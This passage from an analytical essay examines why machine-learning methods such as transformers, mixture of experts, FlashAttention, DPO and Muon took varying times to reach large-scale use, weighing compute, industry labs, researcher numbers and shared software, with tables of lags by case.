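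### Whether a new paradigm would spread at once

If lags were long because compute was scarce, a completely new approach might now spread very quickly. Scott Alexander made this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), a reply to people who think human-level AI must be far off because language models can't reach it. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. Now that companies have done that, he argues, a new paradigm invented in 2030 could quickly get enormous amounts of compute from any leading lab "willing to bet on it."

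Alexander estimates the time until such an invention separately, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. In one common version, the chance that a successor takes more than x years to appear is T / (T + x), where T is the current method's age. Transformers were nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, which leaves his 25% chance of a successor within three years. Adding the transformer's adoption lag of 28 months would extend three years to more than five, but Alexander argues that this lag has largely disappeared.

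The transformer's history does not fit well with the idea that abundant compute explains the change, because AlphaGo Zero had already used half of GPT-3's compute in 2017, the year the transformer was published. Companies lacked software for large training runs and evidence that larger language models would be worth the money. A new paradigm would need its own evidence, though the software is now far better and companies know how to extrapolate from small runs to large ones.

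The more closely a new paradigm resembles current models, the more of the existing compute it could reuse. Kimi Delta Attention went from preprint to use in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in nine months, but it consists of matrix operations that run well on GPUs, and it replaced only some of the layers in a familiar design. An approach that ran at 1% of a GPU's top speed would waste most of companies' existing compute. Before companies could use it at large scale, someone would have to rewrite it for existing chips, as researchers did for state-space models, or spend years developing new ones.

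Labs' reluctance to risk new paradigms may be a larger obstacle, as Alexander partly concedes. He expects it to last while language models keep improving with scale. If that improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the proposals they already have. That would be quick, but adoption lag is measured from publication, so a paradigm first described in 2027 and ignored until progress stalled in 2033 would have a lag of more than six years, much like older methods that were adopted only after circumstances changed.

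### Competition for compute inside the labs

Total compute is growing fast. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. In an earlier analysis of GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, Epoch AI noted that companies had kept building data centers while the growth of their training runs slowed. This leaves companies with more compute relative to the size of a run, and the explanation depends on that kind of surplus.

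But researchers still have to compete for compute. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as scarce across the industry. One example is Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote both the transformer paper and the 2017 paper on sparse mixture of experts. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring him back. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favor of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI. If a researcher with that record can lose compute, an unknown researcher with an untested method is likely to have more trouble getting it.

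Research institutes ration compute more openly. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, from October 2026, explains how the institute uses time budgets and fair shares to prioritize important projects and shorten the wait for GPUs.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. The lack of an obvious bottleneck suggests that experiments were not about to run short of compute.

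Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

Ruling out training compute also doesn't rule out compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without it. His post uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

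progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labor includes work done by AI. Doubling labor alone makes progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both inputs makes it twice as fast. To double the pace through labor alone, a company would need 3.5 times as much labor. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive. If it did expand them, AI's own share of the speed-up falls below half, to 44% (55% of METR's 80%).

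The calculation is based on Anthropic's incentives, not on figures for how much compute its experiments used. It is still compatible with METR's finding, because a company that can keep buying compute won't see it as a bottleneck. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) also assume that spending on compute feeds into better algorithms. If it does, slower growth in compute would delay new methods as well as larger models.

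Some AI developers, however, may have committed to more servers than they now need, according to The Information's December 2026 article *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, which drew partly on conversations with brokers. A startup's surplus doesn't help a team at Google whose allocation has been cut, but others could rent the chips to test a new method.

Testing a new method can take little compute, even where compute is scarce. Moonlight took less than 3% as much compute as Kimi K2. OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, and 3% of that is $15 million, or 0.3% of its R&D compute budget. A lab can afford many tests of that size. A method that would overtake the transformer only in a full-size run is harder to fund, because its supporters would have to ask for the large budget before they had results to justify it.

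## Whether industry labs, more researchers or shared software explain the change

A company with enough chips still has to hear about a method, trust it and write the code for it. Industry labs now employ many of the inventors, far more researchers can test each idea, and shared software has made tests easier to run. Each of these changes could have shortened lags. But they all happened while compute was growing, so we can't tell from the overall timing which of them mattered. It is more useful to work out which methods should have spread quickly under each explanation.

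### Inventors, compute and products in one company

University researchers who invent a method have to persuade a company to spend money on it. Inventors in an industry lab work for the organization that owns the chips and sells the product, so they can skip that step.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 (91.6%) to industry and only one to academia. Epoch AI selects these models by hand. Universities still produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11.5% for industry.

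In a 2023 *Science* paper described by MIT Sloan, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson argued that industry was also taking the lead in basic AI research. Industry's share of the ten largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Companies hired 21% of new North American PhDs in AI in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The share of leading conference papers with an industry co-author grew more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020.

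Companies also invent most of the methods that end up in large models. Of the 36 catalogued innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, Barnett traces 29 to industry and seven to universities. The university innovations include FlashAttention, AdamW and RMSNorm. According to *Who is leading in AI* (2023), AI papers involving companies also receive about twice as many citations as others, but that could reflect better resources or better-known names as much as better methods.

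If doing the research and deployment in one company were the main cause of shorter lags, methods would reach large-scale use sooner when the inventor's employer is also the first large user. The table gives median lags for the 20 methods published since 2014 that have reached large-scale use, again separating parts of an existing system from whole new systems.

| Type | Inventor's employer used it first | Another organization used it first |
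|---|---|---|
| Parts | 11 months (5 methods) | 10 months (11 methods) |
| Systems | 55 months (3 methods) | 57 months (1 method) |

Methods from industry labs took about as long to reach large-scale use as methods from elsewhere. This comparison is slightly unfair to industry labs because the lags for batch normalization and residual connections leave out the inventors' own record results. If those results counted, the median lag for parts would be nine months for those invented inside a company and 14 months for those invented outside, a modest advantage for industry labs.

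Industry labs also existed before the lags became short. Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks at AT&T's Bell Labs, but they were not used at large scale until 2012. In 2017, Google had the inventors of sparse mixture of experts, as well as the chips and products to use it, and still took 59 months to do so at large scale. An industry lab can speed up adoption once a method is clearly worth using, but it doesn't seem to make the method worth using any sooner.

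### Zero and negative lags

Industry labs also decide when the public hears about a method, which changes the measured lag even if nobody works any faster:

measured lag = time from invention to use − time from invention to publication

Suppose a company always needs 12 months to bring an invention into a large model. The lag from publication to use is nine months if the company publishes three months after the invention, zero if it publishes the method in the model's own report, and −12 months if it publishes 24 months after the invention.

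Like DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, Moonshot's QK-Clip had a lag of zero. Moonshot published this fix for exploding attention scores in the report on Kimi K2, which was trained with it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an example of a negative lag, where large-scale use comes before publication. In this system, language models propose changes to a program, and automatic tests determine which versions to keep. Google DeepMind said when it announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 that a rule the system had found for assigning jobs to machines had been running in Google's data centers for over a year. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. If this counts as AlphaEvolve's first large-scale use, its lag is below −12 months. The rule is not a machine learning method, so it would fit poorly in a list of adoption lags, but the system that found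 it could reasonably be included.

Outsiders know about this negative lag only because the company mentioned it. They usually can't tell how long a lab used a method before publishing it. If a lab never publishes a method, as with the training algorithm behind OpenAI's o1, there is no publication date from which to measure a lag.

Publication may also be getting slower. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on strategically important generative AI papers. Stanford HAI counts 19 papers by industry alone among the 100 most cited AI papers of 2022, but only six among those of 2024. The drop is consistent with growing secrecy, but it is weak evidence because papers that companies write with universities are counted separately. Google still contributed to seven of the top 100 in 2024.

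Barnett's dates for DeepSeek-V3 allow one estimate of how much of the apparent decline in lags could come from in-house methods and late publication. The table shows the median age of the innovations when DeepSeek released the model, with and without the five that DeepSeek developed itself.

| Innovations in DeepSeek-V3 | All | Without DeepSeek's own |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 28 months (17) | 39 months (12) |
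| 2022 or later | 12 months (11) | 21 months (6) |

Counting DeepSeek's own work nearly halves the median age of the innovations from 2022 or later. Someone comparing this model with an older one built mostly from outsiders' methods could mistake the lower median for faster adoption.

The effect on adoption lags is much smaller. The median lag for parts published since 2022 is nine months, with or without the three methods that their inventors' employers used first. Adding QK-Clip and DeepSeek's multi-token prediction, which both have a lag of zero, lowers the median only to eight and a half months. In-house methods therefore explain very little of the fall in the median, which was 21 months for parts published from 2014 to 2017.

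Google DeepMind's reported embargo policy came too late to affect the methods of 2022 to 2024, but embargoes could matter more in future. If half of all new methods came from labs that delayed publication by six months, the average measured lag would fall by three months, a quarter of the 12-month decline for parts.

### More people testing each idea

The number of researchers has grown greatly. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* records 101 papers at the leading neural-network conference in 1989, the year convolutional networks were published. In 2025 the conference, now called NeurIPS, accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid main-track submissions, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

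Submissions to ICLR, another leading conference, also rose 68% in a year, from 11,603 for 2025 to 19,525 for 2026 (ICLR, 2026). According to Stanford HAI, the yearly number of AI publications in computer science grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. About 62,500 of the 2024 publications were preprints or other papers in online repositories.

Submissions have grown faster than research effort. ICLR estimates that about 20% of the papers submitted for 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference, and about 40% of those came from people who had submitted several such papers. It now limits authors to one such paper. Removing the full 20% would still leave about 15,600 submissions, a third more than the total for 2025.

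More researchers should shorten lags because somebody is likely to test a promising method sooner. But researchers also publish methods, and each new method competes for their time:

tests per method = researchers × tests per researcher / new methods

If the number of researchers and the number of methods both grow tenfold, the typical method gets no more tests than before. At ICLR, the number of reviewers rose from 18,325 in 2025 to 21,674 in 2026, but submissions rose much faster, so the number of reviewers per submission fell from 1.6 to 1.1. This shows how each paper can get less attention as a field grows, though one year at one conference can't establish a trend.

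Researchers' attention is uneven, so having more of them may still speed up the testing of famous methods. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, for example, were critically compared with ordinary networks within about three months. More researchers should speed up rejection as well as adoption, which the other explanations predict less clearly. Testing this properly would require the dates of negative results for many methods, but researchers often don't publish negative results.

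The timing is a bigger difficulty for the idea that having more researchers shortened the lag. NeurIPS had 1,676 attendees in 2012 and 3,852 in 2015 (NeurIPS, 2025). By 2025, attendance was about 26,400, including online participants, or almost seven times the 2015 figure. Yet FlashAttention and Muon took about as long to spread as batch normalization and residual connections, which spread within ten months in 2015. Most of the growth came after AlexNet and was probably a result of deep learning's success. The growth after 2015 can't have caused the drop in lags that had already happened by then.

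### The age of cited papers

If methods spread faster, researchers should build on newer work and cite more recent papers, as they have in research on language processing. In 2023, Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers in the field and found that the median age of cited papers rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall. They also found that 62% of citations went to work from the previous five years and only 17% to work more than ten years old.

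In 2024, Hoa Nguyen and Steffen Eger found the same pattern throughout AI, using about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields. In the AI fields, the average age of cited work fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than seven in 2022.

A growing literature lowers citation age mechanically, however, because a larger share of all papers is recent. Suppose the number of papers grows at a rate g, and authors' interest in any given paper fades at a rate d per year. The average age of a citation is then

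average age = 1 / (g + d)

The average age is 12 years if g + d is 0.083 and seven years if it is 0.143. Growth six percentage points a year faster would therefore eventually cause the entire fall, even if authors' interest in a paper faded no sooner than before.

The growing number of papers may not fully explain why researchers cite newer work. In a 2024 study of 20 fields, Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues found that the age of cited papers had declined even after adjusting for that growth, with the strongest decline in natural language processing. But citing newer work is only indirect evidence of faster adoption. A researcher who cites ten recent variants of the transformer is still using a method from 2017, and the variants may never be used in a large model.

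Patents offer even less evidence. According to a Stanford HAI report, most AI patents receive their first citation within two to three years. The report compares countries rather than years, so it can't show whether that time has changed.

### Libraries that compute the gradients

To train a network with a new kind of layer, a developer needs the gradient of the loss with respect to every parameter. Researchers once had to work out the formulas by hand and program them, and they could easily mistake an error in this work for a flaw in the method. Automatic differentiation libraries now compute the gradients.

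The library records each step of a calculation and then applies the rules of calculus backward. Suppose a one-parameter model multiplies its input x by w, and its loss is the squared difference from a target t:

u = wx, e = u − t, L = e²

Going backward, the library multiplies the derivatives of the three steps:

dL/dw = 2e × 1 × x

With w = 3, x = 2 and t = 5, the error e is 1 and the gradient is 4. The procedure is the same for a large network with billions of parameters. A researcher who invents a layer therefore has to program only its forward calculation, unless the layer needs special code to run fast.

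Theano, a library from the University of Montreal, could compute gradients automatically by 2010. Google released TensorFlow in 2015, and PyTorch followed in January 2017. These last two later dominated the field, but they came too late to explain why batch normalization spread within ten months of its February 2015 paper. Older libraries could have helped.

The amount of released code has grown along with the libraries. Stanford HAI counts 1,549 AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2011 and about 5.6 million in 2025. Most are personal experiments that few people notice. Only about 207,000 have at least ten stars, which users give to bookmark a project, and stars are weak evidence that the code works.

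Unlike the other explanations, the shared software explanation implies that lags depend mainly on how easily a method fits into existing code. This agrees well with the cases. DPO, GRPO and residual connections needed only small changes to existing code and reached large-scale use in 14 months or less. Sparse mixture of experts needed software that most companies didn't have, and took almost five years. But ease of integration can't be the only factor, since SwiGLU is only a few lines of code and still took 26 months.

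### Released weights and the copying of LLaMA

With an open-weight model, a developer can copy a complete design that already works at scale, test changes on the trained model and use software that other people wrote for it.

LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, is the clearest example. It combined RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary position embedding, each of which Google or DeepMind had already used in a large model. None of 15 well-known language models from the original transformer to the end of 2022 combined all three. About three quarters of 37 well-known models released between LLaMA and December 2025 used all three.

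This convergence doesn't prove that the three methods are the best available, because developers had good reason to copy them even if an alternative was slightly better. Developers knew the combination worked, fast GPU code for it already existed, and a new model with the same design could run in existing software with few changes.

LLaMA came too late to shorten the time to first large-scale use for any of the three. It seems to have shortened the time from first large-scale use to standard use. Shared models should have their largest effect in that later period, because the first company to use a method at scale has nobody to copy.

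However, developers are sharing less about how they train the largest models. According to Stanford HAI, they did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and released it under an open-source license for only four. In 2020, about as many notable models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. Public software libraries keep improving, but outsiders can see less of how the leading companies use them.

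### How good software can slow new methods

Software that makes one method easy to use can also make competing methods less attractive. In the test on GPT-2, FlashAttention made attention almost six times as fast. Before its release in May 2022, a competing layer that was twice as fast as ordinary attention would have been well worth trying. Afterward, the same layer would have taken almost three times as long as attention.

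Anyone who invented a new layer would have to write GPU code as good as the code for existing layers before they could compare them fairly. Few research groups have the skills or time to do that for an unproven method, and a company has little reason to do it for them. A developer who uses the layer also has to add it to the programs for training, serving and compressing models.

State-space models had to compete with attention while engineers kept making it faster, which helps explain why they took so long to reach large-scale use. Shared software may therefore have widened the gap in adoption time between new transformer components and new architectures. It made small changes to a standard transformer very easy to try and raised the performance that a replacement for attention has to match.

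### Seven years as a guide to a new family of algorithms

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a very different kind of algorithm to replace language models and argues that it could mature quickly. Deep learning took about seven years to go from AlexNet to a mature industry. By 2019, developers had PyTorch, Google's specialized chips, many online courses and models with more than a billion parameters.

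A new family of algorithms could draw on existing data centers, investors willing to spend millions of dollars on one training run, and the many people who already know how to spread a calculation over thousands of chips. Byrnes concludes that the equivalent process should take less than seven years.

One objection is that the tools are specialized. Engineers built PyTorch for neural networks, and much of the newer software is specifically for transformers. A different algorithm would probably have its own bottlenecks. Byrnes agrees that some of the tools would be useless for it, but points out that people already use JAX, a Google library similar to PyTorch, for calculations unrelated to deep learning. Deep learning developers likewise benefited from Docker and Kubernetes, general tools for running software on many machines.

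A critic also argued that a lack of libraries can't have held language models back, because TensorFlow and PyTorch were both available before OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. Byrnes replied that the libraries are much better now. PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, can make some programs up to twice as fast, and software for distributed training, saving progress and monitoring runs has also improved.

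Other critics doubt that a new approach would mature so suddenly. New technologies usually appear in a poor version before a good one, and each improvement takes time to find. One critic estimated a chance of about 10% that AI will make a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before it can fully automate AI research. The history of state-space models supports this view, since researchers spent years fixing weaknesses in earlier designs before Moonshot scaled up its own version.

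Sparse mixture of experts took just over eight years to go from the 2017 paper to standard use, even though it needed no new family of algorithms and could reuse nearly everything that companies had built for deep learning. So although seven years is a reasonable guess for a new family, it is not a safe upper limit.

The seven years also start late. They begin with AlexNet, the first large-scale use of convolutional networks, which came 23 years after the networks were published. Byrnes's comparison therefore covers only the period after a method has proved itself and sets no limit on how long it can go unnoticed before then. Byrnes expects most of the work on a new approach to happen before it looks relevant, because it will struggle to get attention until it can do something that language models can't. After that, he expects it to lead to superintelligence within two years. If he is right,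 the time from publication to large-scale use could still be long, with nearly all of it passing before the method gets much attention.

### The explanations and the cases

No explanation fits every case. Compute best explains the long wait before 2012, while how easily a method fits into existing software best explains the differences since then. The number of researchers and the concentration of work in industry labs both kept growing after 2015, but the shortest lags hardly changed. The table gives a judgment of whether each explanation helps explain the lag in each case.

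| Case | Lag | Compute and data | Industry labs | More researchers | Shared software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 23 years | Yes: far too little of both in 1989 | No: Bell Labs was an industry lab | Partly: the field was tiny | Partly: few shared tools |
| Batch normalization, residual connections | 10 and 9.5 months | Yes: existing hardware was enough | Partly: companies invented them, but rivals also used them | No: most of the growth came later | Yes: very little code |
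| Transformer | 28 months | Partly: enough compute for large models by 2017 | Partly: Google used its own invention | No clear effect | Partly: tools for very large models were missing |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 59 months | No: Alphabet had enough compute | No: Google had everything in-house | No: many people could read the paper | Yes: suitable tools were missing |
| RLHF | 55 months | Partly: it needed a model like GPT-3 | No: OpenAI helped invent it | No clear effect | Partly: it needed a new pipeline |
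| State-space layers | 57 months | Partly: little to gain on short texts | No: Moonshot adopted outside work | No clear effect | Yes: attention had better code |
| FlashAttention | 9 months | Yes: it saved time on existing chips | No: university researchers led the work | No clear effect | Yes: public code, same output |
| DPO | 14 months | Yes: cheaper than PPO | No: it came from Stanford | No clear effect | Yes: it mostly changed the loss |
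| GRPO | 11 months | Yes: no value network | Yes: DeepSeek invented and used it | No clear effect | Yes: it fitted an existing pipeline |
| Muon | 9 months | Yes: Moonshot could test it at once | Partly: Moonshot made it work at scale | Yes: contestants tested it in public | Partly: public code, but large runs needed more |
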